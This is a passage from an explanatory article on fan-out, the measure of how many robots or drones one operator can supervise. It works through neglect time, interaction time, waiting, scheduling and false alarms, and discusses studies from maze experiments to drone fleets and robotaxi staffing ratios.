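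If neglect time is 72 seconds, a test with one robot gives a fan-out of 1 + 72/8 = 10. But interaction time in a team of N robots is 7 + N seconds, so the operator can manage the team only if

(N − 1) · (7 + N) ≤ 72

The limit is about 6.4 robots, so the operator can run six instead of ten.

A one-robot test can also lead a designer to improve the wrong part of the interface. Suppose a new control panel halves the time for planning and entering commands, from 6 seconds to 3. With one robot, interaction time falls to 5 seconds and the calculated fan-out rises from 10 to 15. With a real team, the operator's limit rises only from six robots to seven. A display that picked out the next robot and showed its recent history might keep the time for choosing a robot and regaining context as short as it is with one robot. The operator could then run ten robots, but the one-robot test would show no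 improvement.

Such displays do not always work. Lewis and colleagues found that advice on which robot to attend to did not improve operators' performance. Mitchell and colleagues compared four levels of computer support for one person supervising four highly autonomous drones. The drones had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit. One level predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the workload. It produced the worst performance, because people tried to perfect the schedules of all the drones at once instead of dealing with what was about to happen.

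The time it takes to switch between robots can also depend on the order in which the operator visits them. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, pointed out that switching between kinds of task takes time because the operator has to change mental models, and that this time varies with the combination of vehicles.

Suppose an operator has two robots surveying a coast and two inspecting bridges. Each needs 8 seconds of planning and commands. Turning to a robot of the same kind takes 2 seconds, and turning to one of the other kind takes 6. If the operator visits both coastal robots and then both bridge robots, a round takes 48 seconds and no robot is alone for more than 38 seconds. If the operator alternates between the two kinds, every switch takes 6 seconds, a round takes 56 seconds, and each robot is alone for 42 seconds. With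 a neglect time of 40 seconds, only the first order keeps all four robots above the threshold.

### Why robots wait

Robots may have to wait even when the operator has plenty of free time on average. Suppose two robots each have an interaction time of 10 seconds and an average neglect time of 30 seconds. Each takes 25% of the operator's time, so together they take half. In the following case, robot 1 happens to work for 35 seconds and robot 2 for 25:

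| Time | Operator | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | Instructs robot 1 | Receives instructions | Has not started |
| 10–20 s | Instructs robot 2 | Works | Receives instructions |
| 20–45 s | Free | Works | Works |
| 45–55 s | Instructs robot 1 | Receives instructions | Waits |
| 55–65 s | Instructs robot 2 | Works | Receives instructions |

The operator has nothing to do for 25 seconds, and then both robots need help at once. Robot 2 loses 10 seconds because the operator cannot save the free time for later.

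Nehme and Cummings listed three assumptions that rule out such waits in the basic equation. Requests for help arrive one at a time and get an immediate response, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle. They also described a correction that Cummings and colleagues had proposed, which divides waiting into three kinds:

- *Interaction wait time* (WTI) is the part of an interaction during which the robot is performing poorly, for example while it stands idle and the operator plans a new route.
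- *Wait time in the queue* (WTQ) is time that a robot spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one.
- *Situation awareness wait time* (WTSA) is time that a robot spends waiting because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

The corrected equation is

FO = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

where Σ means the sum of all the waits of that kind. It leaves out WTI because interaction time already includes it. For a robot with a neglect time of 35 seconds and an interaction time of 10, the basic equation gives 4.5. If the robot also waits in each cycle for 3 seconds in the queue and 4 seconds unnoticed, the corrected equation gives 1 + 35/17, or about 3.1.

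This correction counts the time a robot waits as time the operator spends on it. But the operator is busy with another robot during a queue wait, and may be idle while a robot waits unnoticed. The result is therefore lower than the number of robots that would fill the operator's time, and it falls as robots wait longer.

The corrected equation also requires a test with several robots, since a lone robot never has to queue behind others. Crandall and Cummings applied it to their 2007 maze experiment. The basic equation had given higher estimates there when they took the measurements from larger teams. The corrected equation gave fairly consistent estimates from all team sizes, because the longer waits in larger teams offset the longer neglect times. However, these estimates were lower than the four to six robots with which people did best.

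In the experiment with four drones, Mitchell and colleagues found that lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Because such waiting is hard to eliminate, they expected it to set a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Faster commands would help little, since the operator has to notice a problem first.

More automation reduces how much the operator must notice, but it can introduce other risks. The highest level of support in the experiment was *management by exception*, in which the computer goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. It gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake.

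### Uneven times and the largest team

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded that when neglect and interaction times vary, or the robots differ, the largest team one person can manage is always at least as large as the basic fan-out. Mau therefore called fan-out a lower bound, although researchers usually treat it as an upper bound. This conclusion seems to contradict the wait-time correction. Mau and Dolan (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, reported the same finding from the same line of work.

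Both views can be right, because "largest team" has more than one meaning. Mau was interested in larger teams because they might get more work done without taking more of a person's time. By that standard, another robot is worth adding as long as the operator is sometimes idle, even if some robots have to wait. A designer who cannot let robots wait needs a smaller team.

The two robots in the timeline can show how far apart these limits are. Their fan-out is 1 + 30/10 = 4. Suppose now that both times vary a great deal, so that a working robot is equally likely to need help in any second, however long it has been alone, and an interaction is equally likely to end in any second. For a team of N robots, the share of time for which the operator is idle is then 1/S(N), where

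S(0) = 1 and S(N) = 1 + N · (IT / NT) · S(N − 1)

The other figures follow from the idle time:

| Team | Operator idle | Average number of robots working alone | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots, fixed times | 0% | 3.0 | 0 s |
| 2 robots, varying times | 53% | 1.4 | 2.5 s |
| 4 robots, varying times | 21% | 2.4 | 10 s |
| 5 robots, varying times | 11% | 2.7 | 16 s |
| 6 robots, varying times | 5% | 2.8 | 23 s |
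| 8 robots, varying times | 1% | 3.0 | 41 s |

With fixed times, four robots take up all of the operator's time, so a fifth would add nothing. When the times vary, the operator of four robots is idle 20% of the time, and a fifth and sixth robot each add some work. In this sense, fan-out is a lower bound on the number of robots that add work. But varying times also mean that four robots do less work than the equation implies, and that each waits 10 seconds on average each time it needs help. If the average wait must be no more than 5 seconds, the operator can run only two robots.

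How long a robot can acceptably wait depends on its task. A survey robot stopped in a field may lose only time, while a drone circling a target may run out of fuel or miss its deadline. Neither version of the fan-out equation includes a limit on waiting time, so the designer has to set one separately.

### Choosing a better order

The operator can reduce waiting by serving robots in a better order. A robot's *downtime* is the time it spends waiting for help and receiving it. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan gave the example of two robots that ask for help at the same moment, one needing 10 units of time and the other 5. If the operator starts with the longer job, the robots are down for 10 and 15 units, a total of 25. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 20.

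The decision is harder when the second request arrives while the operator is already working on the first. Mau and Dolan assumed that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning, as it might if a robot was picking up a soil sample. If the first job takes a₁, the second takes a₂ and the second request arrives Δt later, interrupting reduces total downtime only if

a₁ > a₂ + 2Δt

The delay between the two jobs counts twice because an interruption wastes the work already done on the first job, and because the second robot, whose job arrived later, has less time left to wait for the first job to finish. Suppose the first job takes 10 units and a job of 7 units arrives 2 units later. Since 10 is less than 7 + (2 × 2), the operator should finish the first job. Total downtime is then 25 units, compared with 26 after an interruption.

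Mau and Dolan turned this comparison into a scheduling rule for larger groups. If several robots are waiting, the operator takes the shortest job first. They simulated 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 units and counted how many the operator finished helping within one neglect time. For comparison, they used NT/IT, which is the basic fan-out without the extra 1:

| Average interaction times | NT / IT | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
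|---|---|---|---|
| 15, with little variation | 12 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| 15, with more variation | 12 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 5, 25 or 45 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 45 or 85 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 5, 85 or 165 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Serving robots in order of arrival gave results slightly below the ratio in every case. The new rule did much better when job lengths varied widely.

These counts do not show that an operator could keep a team of 11 robots working indefinitely. In the third case, the operator finished 11 jobs in 180 units, which is at most about 16 units per job, although the average job takes 25. The operator must have done mostly short jobs and left the long ones. If each of the 25 robots needs help once per neglect time, together they need about 625 units of attention in every 180, so most of the long jobs would never get done. Mau and Dolan acknowledged that long jobs may wait a very long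 time when many robots are queuing, and suggested giving important jobs more weight.

The reduction in downtime is more useful to a designer. With mixed job lengths, the new rule cut downtime by up to about half compared with serving robots in order of arrival. The rule requires each robot to estimate how long the help it needs will take, and the operator to serve robots in the order the computer sets. A robot stuck for an unknown reason may not be able to estimate this.

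### False alarms

An operator may also lose time to false alarms, attending to robots that do not need help. The basic model assumes that operators switch between robots only when the robots' performance requires it. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, changed the fan-out measure to include the extra demand from false alarms.

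A robot with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 35 seconds takes up 10 seconds of the operator's time in every 45, which gives a fan-out of 4.5. If the operator also makes one needless 5-second check per cycle, the robot takes up 15 seconds in every 45, and fan-out falls to 3. This assumes that the check doesn't affect the robot. The loss would be greater if the operator changed a good plan by mistake.

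Elara and colleagues tested their version with simulated and real humanoid soccer robots, some under direct remote control and some semi-autonomous. The estimated fan-out dropped significantly in every case. Including time spent on false alarms in the equation can only lower the estimate, so a drop was expected, but its size suggests that false alarms are too common to leave out. *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions* (Elara, 2011) defined two measures, *false alarm time* and *false alarm demand*, and extended the model to teams of independent or cooperating robots.

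An interface that alerts the operator at the first sign of trouble should leave fewer robots waiting unnoticed, but it will also raise more false alarms, calling the operator to robots that would have recovered by themselves. A designer who considers only one of these effects will make the alerts too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

### Measuring the operator's choice of robot

Neglect time and interaction time can both be measured with a single robot, but neither shows how well an operator divides attention among several. Crandall and Cummings proposed measuring this separately, which gave them three classes of measure:

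- *Interaction efficiency* covers how long interactions take and how much they improve a robot's performance.
- *Neglect efficiency* covers how well a robot performs while the operator is attending to something else.
- *Attention allocation efficiency* covers how quickly the operator chooses the next robot and how good that choice is.

The time spent choosing a robot can be classed as interaction time or as attention allocation. Crandall and Cummings counted it as interaction time in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (March 2007), but listed it under attention allocation in their October 2007 paper. Anyone comparing interaction times from different studies has to check which convention each one uses.

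In their maze experiment, each person completed six eight-minute sessions. The robots had to collect up to 22 objects and leave before the maze "blew up" at the end of the session. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, which simulated identifying something in a robot's camera picture. The screen showed which robots had finished a task or needed help, but people decided which to serve.

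Crandall and Cummings judged those decisions by using a computer simulation to estimate the best robot to serve in each situation, then calculating how often people had chosen it. People made that choice less often as the number of robots grew. A one-robot test would not show this decline because the operator has only one robot to choose.

They then tried to predict how teams of other sizes would perform. A method from 2005 used interaction times and average performance, but no measure of attention allocation. It predicted that three robots would be best when the data came from teams of two, four or eight, and five when the data came from teams of six. It also assumed that performance levels off after its peak, so it could not predict the lower scores of the largest teams.

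Crandall and Cummings's new simulation used four models built from the experiment: how a robot behaves with attention, how it behaves without it, how long the operator takes to choose a robot, and which robot the operator is likely to choose. They averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each prediction. The predictions followed the general trend in both objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic.

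The predictions became less accurate as the difference in team size increased, especially when the data came from teams of two. Crandall and Cummings attributed this partly to people choosing robots differently in larger teams and robots behaving differently under neglect. Measuring all three classes improves the model, but a designer still needs data from a team close to the intended size.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), a later study with 64 people, showed some of the mistakes behind the lower scores. People with eight vehicles sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, although on average they could not manage more than six. They also sent too many in towards the end, and in the last minute rushed to redirect the vehicles to the exits, often too late to save them.

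People could have left the extra vehicles outside, and some did. If everyone had, performance should have levelled off at six vehicles instead of falling. Part of the decline therefore came from poor decisions about how many vehicles to use, not only from a lack of time to attend to them. This casts some doubt on Olsen and Wood's assumption that people can simply ignore surplus robots.

All these corrections work best for independent robots. If two robots have to push a box together, the operator may need to alternate rapidly between them to keep them synchronized. Separate averages for each robot do not include this work, so adding them up underestimates the attention the pair needs.

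## Separating what the robot can do from what the operator expects

Neglect time mixes what a robot can do with what its operator expects of it. A robot able to drive alone for two minutes has a neglect time of 30 seconds in practice if its operator never trusts it for longer. Olsen and Wood met this problem in 2004, when people left robots alone for much less time than the robots could manage, and got round it by measuring activity time instead. In 2025, Perkins and colleagues split neglect time into two parts:

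- *self-sufficient time*, which is how long the robot can work without help
- *estimated time*, which is how long the operator thinks it can

In this model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, the *potential fan-out*, which an operator could reach only under ideal conditions. *Actual fan-out* is the number of robots the operator keeps at work. It falls further below the potential as the operator's estimates of what the robots can do become less accurate.

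### Coming back too early or too late

Perkins and colleagues have their own formula for actual fan-out, but the basic equation is enough to show why a wrong estimate lowers it. Suppose an operator has four robots with an interaction time of 10 seconds. Each can work alone for 35 seconds and also works while receiving instructions, so the potential fan-out is 1 + 35/10 = 4.5. Leaving aside clashes between robots, the results for different estimates are:

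| Operator returns after | Operator busy | Robots at work on average |
|---|---|---|
| 35 s (correct) | 89% | 4.0 |
| 15 s | 100% | 2.5 |
| 60 s | 57% | 2.6 |
| 15 s or 55 s, equally often | 89% | 3.1 |

An operator who insists on returning to each robot after 15 seconds has time for only 1 + 15/10 = 2.5 robots, and the rest of the team sits idle. The early visits waste attention because each robot could have worked for another 20 seconds. If the operator took all four robots in turn, each would be alone for 30 seconds and none would stop.

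An operator who returns after 60 seconds wastes the robots' time instead. Each robot works for 45 seconds out of every 70, then stands idle until the operator comes back. More robots would make up for this. With seven, the operator would always be busy and an average of 4.5 robots would be working. Extra robots don't help an operator who returns too early, because that operator has no time left for them.

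Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. In the last row, the average estimate is right, but the robots still lose time whenever the operator is late, and the operator gains nothing from being early at other times. A designer who put the average of 35 seconds into the basic equation would get a fan-out of 4.5, but only 3.5 robots would be working, even with enough robots to keep this operator busy.

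The activity-time formula, AT / IT, can also overestimate fan-out, because it is exact only when the operator is always busy. For the operator who returns after 60 seconds, it gives 45/10 = 4.5, although only 2.6 of the four robots are working on average. Some overestimation was therefore likely in any real experiment.

### Testing the model in an escape room

To test the new model, an experimenter needs to measure self-sufficient time, the operator's estimates and the number of working robots in the same session. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, compared 17 earlier simulation set-ups and found only one that tried to isolate the time a person spends on a single robot. They built two simulations based on escape rooms, in which players search for clues and keys to escape before time runs out.

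In the simpler version, the player sends robots across a flat map to fetch coloured letters that serve as keys and take them to locks. Opening a lock may reveal more keys. A player who stays with one robot cannot finish in time. The robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, so the software can calculate how long each order will keep a robot busy. The player has to estimate that time while giving the order.

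Back in the overall view, the player sees only projected paths and countdown timers based on the estimates, not the robots. If the player enters 15 seconds for a 35-second job, the timer runs out 20 seconds early. This isolates the effect of the estimate well, but it is an unusual way to supervise robots. Most operators can glance at a screen and correct a bad guess, though they have no timer for each robot and must remember when to return to it.

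The other version adds walls, moving traffic and locked rooms whose keys the player must find. Robots can plan routes and work through a list of orders, such as going to a room, finding a key of a certain colour and taking it to a door. In some trials they also send messages, such as when they have no task or cannot find a path.

Traffic makes self-sufficient time harder to measure. If a player interrupts a robot after 12 seconds, nobody can observe how long it would have continued. Perkins and colleagues estimated the total by adding the time the robot would have needed to finish its planned path. If that was 20 seconds, its self-sufficient time is 32 seconds. But if traffic would have blocked the robot after another 5 seconds, the true figure is 17. With an interaction time of 10 seconds, the potential fan-out would then be 2.7 instead of 4.2, and a designer relying on the higher figure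 would blame the operator for a shortfall that came from the robot. Perkins and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate might need calibrating in heavy traffic.

Both versions count the active robots, and any activity passes the performance threshold. A robot carrying the wrong key to the wrong door counts the same as one about to open the exit. The experiments therefore measure how many robots a player keeps busy, which may differ from how many are helping the team escape.

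### What the experiments found

In the first published study, the two most commonly used fan-out models both overestimated the number of active robots, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson repeated the comparison in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), using a new setting where the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interactions all added uncertainty. The new model was again the most accurate of the three.

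That study also found that the new model stays bounded after calibration for measurement error, while the older models do not. A bound matters because a prediction above what the robots can do is certainly wrong. The basic equation has no bound if neglect time means how long the operator stays away. For example, if interaction time is 10 seconds and an operator forgets a robot for five minutes, the equation gives a fan-out of 1 + 300/10 = 31, even if the robot stopped after 35 seconds.

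Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, describes three successive experiments in which the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones. Its main conclusion is that team size depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone. For example, if a software update doubles the robots' self-sufficient time from 35 to 70 seconds, the potential fan-out rises from 4.5 to 8, but an operator who still returns after 35 seconds manages only 4.5.

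The group that devised the model ran all of these experiments. The results are good evidence that estimates matter when players have to enter them and cannot watch the robots. The size of the effect for a trained operator with a live camera feed is still unknown.

### The same robot with different people

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, which is independent evidence that operators differ. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so all 27 people saw the same events in each tunnel system until they intervened, and the robot could not have caused differences between people in the same tunnels.

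The situation still affected timing more than the operator's expertise did. On a standard scale, the effect size was 0.31 for the choice of tunnel system and 0.10 for expertise. A designer who measures neglect time with one group of operators should therefore expect a different figure from another group, but a change of surroundings may alter the figure more.

People who waited longer before intervening tended to help the robot more. After people with intermediate or high experience intervened, the robot explored significantly more of the tunnels than it did alone. But the timing may not explain the improvement, because experienced people also pointed the robot away from trouble, while others often sent it in a poor direction. In one tunnel system, the robot did better without help because nothing serious went wrong until near the end of its run.

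Asking people how confident they are would not identify those with poor judgement. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the most experienced group (6.8). The intermediate group averaged only 4.2, although their help was more useful than the novices'. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question, so the averages are rough.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. If a robot asked at the right moment, its operator would not have to estimate anything. The operator could stay away until it called, and would not leave it idle for long afterwards. Choosing the moment is difficult, since a robot that asks too soon raises false alarms.

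The study did not measure fan-out or collect estimates in advance. Because there was only one robot to watch, stepping in early took no attention away from others.

### Prediction or description

A designer can calculate potential fan-out before hiring any operators if they know the robots' self-sufficient time and can take a reasonable interaction time from a similar interface. Actual fan-out is harder to predict because it also requires the operator's estimates. The dissertation bases actual fan-out on the measured match between human and robot, so someone has to observe the human first.

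If the estimates come from the same session as the count of active robots, the model explains that session without predicting it. Its better accuracy is then less impressive, since almost any model should fit better with an extra measurement of what the operator was doing. A harder test would be to collect estimates from one group of people supervising three robots and use them to predict how many of eight robots another group could keep active.

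The new model might pass such a test where older ones do poorly. Crandall and Cummings found that people left robots alone for longer in larger teams, which made neglect times from small teams a poor guide to larger ones. But people may have done so only because they were busy, without changing their estimates of what the robots could do. If those estimates stay about the same as a team grows, they are a better basis for prediction than neglect times. The estimates will change too, though, if people learn to trust robots by being forced to leave them alone.

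Even if the model is only descriptive, a designer can use it to decide what to improve. Suppose two operators each keep 2.5 robots working, but one team has a potential fan-out of 3 and the other has 9. The first operator is already close to the limit, so the designer has to improve the robots or shorten the interactions. For the second team, better training or a display of each robot's remaining work might help more than further autonomy.

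### Commanding robots in groups

The dissertation also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups. Perkins found that group commands were necessary for running large teams but reduced *observability* (how well the operator can see what a single robot is doing) and *directability* (how well the operator can redirect it).

Estimating when to return also becomes harder for the operator, because one return time has to suit the whole group. Suppose a 10-second order sets five robots to work, and they can continue alone for 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 seconds. If the operator returns after 35 seconds, which is the average, two robots have already stopped and two could have kept working. Each robot is active for an average of 39 seconds in each 45-second cycle. With four such groups, about 17 of the 20 robots are working at any moment.

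That is still far more than the four robots this operator could run individually. Grouping works less well when one robot needs separate help. Four groups take up 40 seconds of each 45-second round, so a 10-second correction to a single robot makes the round last 50 seconds and delays the next order to every group. The operator also has to notice the problem on a display that may show only how each group is doing. Losing track of one robot for a few minutes may be acceptable when the robots are searching a field, but much less so when they are carrying wounded people.

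### Why fan-out can be both too high and too low

Perkins and colleagues found that people fall short of fan-out, while Mau called it a lower bound on the largest manageable team.

These results are compatible because Mau counted the robots in the team and Perkins and colleagues counted the robots at work. In the earlier example with varying times and a fan-out of 4, a fifth and a sixth robot each added some work, but the average number of active robots stayed below 4, even including any robots the operator was instructing.

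The operator who returns after 60 seconds is another example. That operator needs seven robots to keep 4.5 working, so the best team is larger than the fan-out even though nobody exceeds the potential.

The two results do conflict for an operator who returns too early. Mau treated the operator as a resource that a scheduling program allocates, with no mistaken beliefs about the robots. An operator who insists on returning every 15 seconds is fully occupied by 2.5 robots, and a fourth adds nothing even though the robots' abilities give a fan-out of 4.5. Fan-out is a lower bound on the useful team size only if the operator is willing to leave each robot alone for as long as it can work unattended.

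## Sizing drone and robot fleets with the equation

A person supervising drones handles several kinds of interruption, some frequent and quick, others rare and slow. A designer can still calculate fan-out by weighting each kind by how often it happens. *FleetScape* used this method to estimate that one pilot could run about ten drones, then tested pilots with five, ten and fifteen.

### Weighting the interruptions

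The drones in the study inspected the walls of buildings in a simulated city centre. Each drone flew itself from one waypoint to the next, took a photograph at each, and went to another wall when it finished. The pilot wore a headset that showed a miniature model of the buildings and drones. The pilot relaunched drones after they recharged, flew a drone by hand if it lost its GPS position or came close to a collision, and gave drones new routes that spread the work better.

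Preliminary studies provided the time for each job, and the design of the test gave an estimate of how often each drone would need it. The last column multiplies the two:

| Job | Time it takes | How often each drone needs it | Share of the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunching | 5 s | Once per 526 s | 0.95% |
| Flying by hand | 38.08 s | 0.4 times per 420 s | 3.63% |
| Giving a new route | 50.94 s | 0.4 times per 420 s | 4.85% |
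| All three | | Once per 263 s | 9.43% |

These times include how long the operator takes to work out what is happening to the drone. The launch command takes almost no time, so nearly all of the 5 seconds for relaunching is spent working this out.

To use the activity-time formula, FO = AT / IT, *FleetScape* needed one activity time and one interaction time. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates of the three jobs and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are their durations, then

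AT = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) ≈ 263 s

IT = (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃) / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) ≈ 24.8 s

FO = AT / IT ≈ 10.6

The weighting matters because relaunches make up half of all interruptions. A plain average of the three durations, 31.3 seconds, would give a fan-out of only 8.4.

There is a shorter way to get the same answer. The sum of the rates appears in both AT and IT, so it cancels out:

FO = 1 / (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃)

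The bottom of this fraction is the drone's attention demand, which is about 9.4%, and 1/0.0943 is 10.6.

The rates have to be per second of clock time, as they are for *FleetScape*'s seven-minute sessions. If a designer counts only the time when a drone is working alone, the sum equals IT / NT, and 1 has to be added to the resulting fan-out.

The shares in the table also show which improvements would help most. Automating every relaunch would remove half of the interruptions but raise fan-out only to 11.8, while halving the time needed to give a new route would raise fan-out to 14.3. Average interaction time is a poor guide to these gains, because automating the relaunches would increase it from 24.8 to 44.5 seconds even though the pilot would have less to do.

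### Testing the estimate with six pilots

Six experienced pilots took part in the main study. Five held a Singapore drone licence, and the sixth had eight years of experience in aerial photography and video. After practising with three and five drones, each pilot flew one seven-minute session with each fleet size, in varying order. The pilots had to cover as many as possible of the 532 waypoints on 18 walls while keeping the drones safe.

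The experimenters paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the drones and the progress of the inspection. The questions about the drones included how many had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop in the next minute. The pilots also rated their workload on a ten-point scale.

The average results were as follows. The predicted load, the total waypoints and the share covered are calculated from *FleetScape*'s figures:

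| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted load on the pilot | 47% | 94% | 141% |
| Waypoints per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Total waypoints | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Share of the 532 waypoints | 37% | 72% | 91% |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of inspection progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

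Total output kept rising past the predicted limit of 10.6 drones, though more slowly. Each extra drone added about 37 waypoints as the fleet grew from five to ten, and about 20 as it grew from ten to fifteen.

Part of this slowdown was unavoidable because the drones had nearly run out of waypoints. Olsen and Wood had the same problem, task saturation, in their mazes. At the pace of the ten-drone fleet, fifteen drones would have covered 573 waypoints, more than the task contained. Even covering every waypoint would have meant an average of only 35.5 per drone. The test therefore cannot show how much of the fall to 32.1 came from the limits of the pilots' attention. A larger set of buildings would have made this clearer.

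The short sessions probably also helped the largest fleet. Each drone lost its GPS position only 0.4 times per session on average. If these failures were random, about two-thirds of the drones had none and could keep working with little help. In a mission lasting several hours, almost every drone would need the pilot, and stopped drones would accumulate if the pilot was overloaded.

The pilot's awareness of the drones had already dropped with a fleet of ten, which is within the estimated fan-out. One likely reason is that ten drones take up 94% of the pilot's time, which leaves about 24 seconds of a seven-minute session for everything else, including checking on drones that have not raised an alarm. A designer can use fan-out to judge whether the pilot has time to deal with the interruptions, but not whether the pilot can keep track of the whole fleet.

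Awareness of the inspection fell much less, and pilots' average score for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. The rise may be partly because the question gets easier. With fifteen drones and only five buildings, a pilot who guesses that every building has a drone will often be right.

The study had only six pilots, so all these comparisons are rough. Workload rose by 1.7 points between five and ten drones, but the ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2 points at every fleet size. *FleetScape* described the study as exploratory.

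### How pilots coped with fifteen drones

With five drones, pilots often intervened to improve the routes, but with fifteen they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms. One pilot explained that with a large fleet "my priority is to keep everyone safe", which left little time to improve the routes.

The fan-out calculation helps explain why this worked. New routes account for about half of the attention each drone takes, but they are optional. Without them, each drone takes 4.6% of the pilot's time, so fan-out rises to about 22 and fifteen drones keep the pilot busy 69% of the time. *FleetScape*'s estimate of 10.6 therefore applies to a pilot who keeps improving routes at the same rate regardless of fleet size.

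One pilot still planned ahead, setting routes before takeoff to avoid trouble later with a fleet of fifteen drones. Others suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that a pilot could monitor and command each group as a whole.

The pilots disagreed about the best fleet size. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights, while others preferred ten as a balance between workload and speed. Two amateurs, one from an earlier trial, preferred fifteen to cover more of the buildings. A licensed pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

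*FleetScape* treated 10.6 as an upper bound for drones with reliable autonomy, and five to ten as the practical range. Outside a simulator, communication delays, poor video and the danger of a real crash would probably make interventions longer and more frequent. If every job took 25% longer and arose 25% more often, the two increases would multiply, so each drone would take 14.7% of the pilot's time and fan-out would fall to 6.8.

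The estimate also leaves out the time drones spend waiting for a busy pilot. Pilots usually assigned new routes near the start of a session. With ten drones, four new routes would take about 204 seconds, almost half of the session. In the simulation, a working drone stopped its automatic inspection when its position error exceeded one metre, and then needed the pilot's help. A drone that lost its position early might therefore have to wait until the pilot finished the routes. Several drones might also need help at once, because the simulated GPS was worse in some areas than in others.

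### Extrapolating from one robot to ten

*Reverse to Advance* estimated the load on an operator without testing a team of robots. Its robot arm learned hard tasks, such as fitting a disk over a rod, partly from recordings of the easier reverse task played backwards. The robot alternated between the two tasks, so taking the disk off also prepared the scene for the next attempt. If removing the disk failed, the arm returned to its starting position and a person fixed the problem.

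The table gives the measurements from one robot for all four tasks, and the resulting load from ten. The last column adds a correction explained below:

| Task | Running time | Help | Load from ten robots | Load with 10 s more per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% | 57% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% | 39% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% | 108% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% | 139% |

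The measured help times are surprisingly short. The robot failed to reset the disk task in 20% of cycles. If that rate held for all 60 practice episodes, it failed 12 times, and the person spent less than two seconds on each failure. That is hardly enough time to notice a problem, walk over and see what went wrong, so the measurement probably covers only the repair.

Someone already standing beside a single robot may need no extra time, but a person looking after ten would have to find the one that failed and get to it. If this added just 10 seconds per failure, the load for the disk task would rise from 8.5% to 57%, and the test-tube and brush tasks would each need more than one person. The mouse task would go from the second-highest load to the lowest because it had few failures.

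As the paper noted, its averages leave out the time robots spend waiting for help. Robots would have to wait even with the original help times. If ten robots on the test-tube task called for help at random times, the person would already be helping another robot for about a quarter of the calls.

The paper suggested reducing these clashes by having the robots practise at different times. Some could practise while others waited for their software to train. There should be plenty of time for this, because the disk task required about 41 minutes of practice and nearly 11 hours of computer training. The 8.5% estimate is based instead on all ten robots practising together. Nobody has tested the staggered schedule.

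The estimate also leaves out the demonstrations that a person records before practice begins. For the disk task, these took about 16 minutes. Ten robots learning the same task could share one set, but ten robots learning different tasks would each need their own.

### Why a robotaxi staffing ratio is not a fan-out

Companies with large fleets sometimes publish how many people supervise their vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. The ratio may have changed since, because DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company had 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

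It would be tempting to call 43 the fan-out of a Waymo car. But the ratio does not show how busy the agents are, how long they spend on each request, or how often a car needs them. Very different cars could lead to the same ratio, as these invented cases show:

| Agents busy | Time per request | Each car needs an agent every | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 s | 7 minutes | 43 |
| 100% | 60 s | 43 minutes | 43 |
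| 25% | 10 s | 29 minutes | 171 |
| 25% | 60 s | 2.9 hours | 171 |

If the agents are always busy and no cars are waiting, the ratio equals the fan-out, but the neglect time and interaction time remain unknown. If the agents have time to spare, the fan-out is higher than the ratio. A company may want that spare time for rush hours and emergencies. The 3,000 cars include any that are parked or charging, so the number of working cars per agent may be lower than 43.

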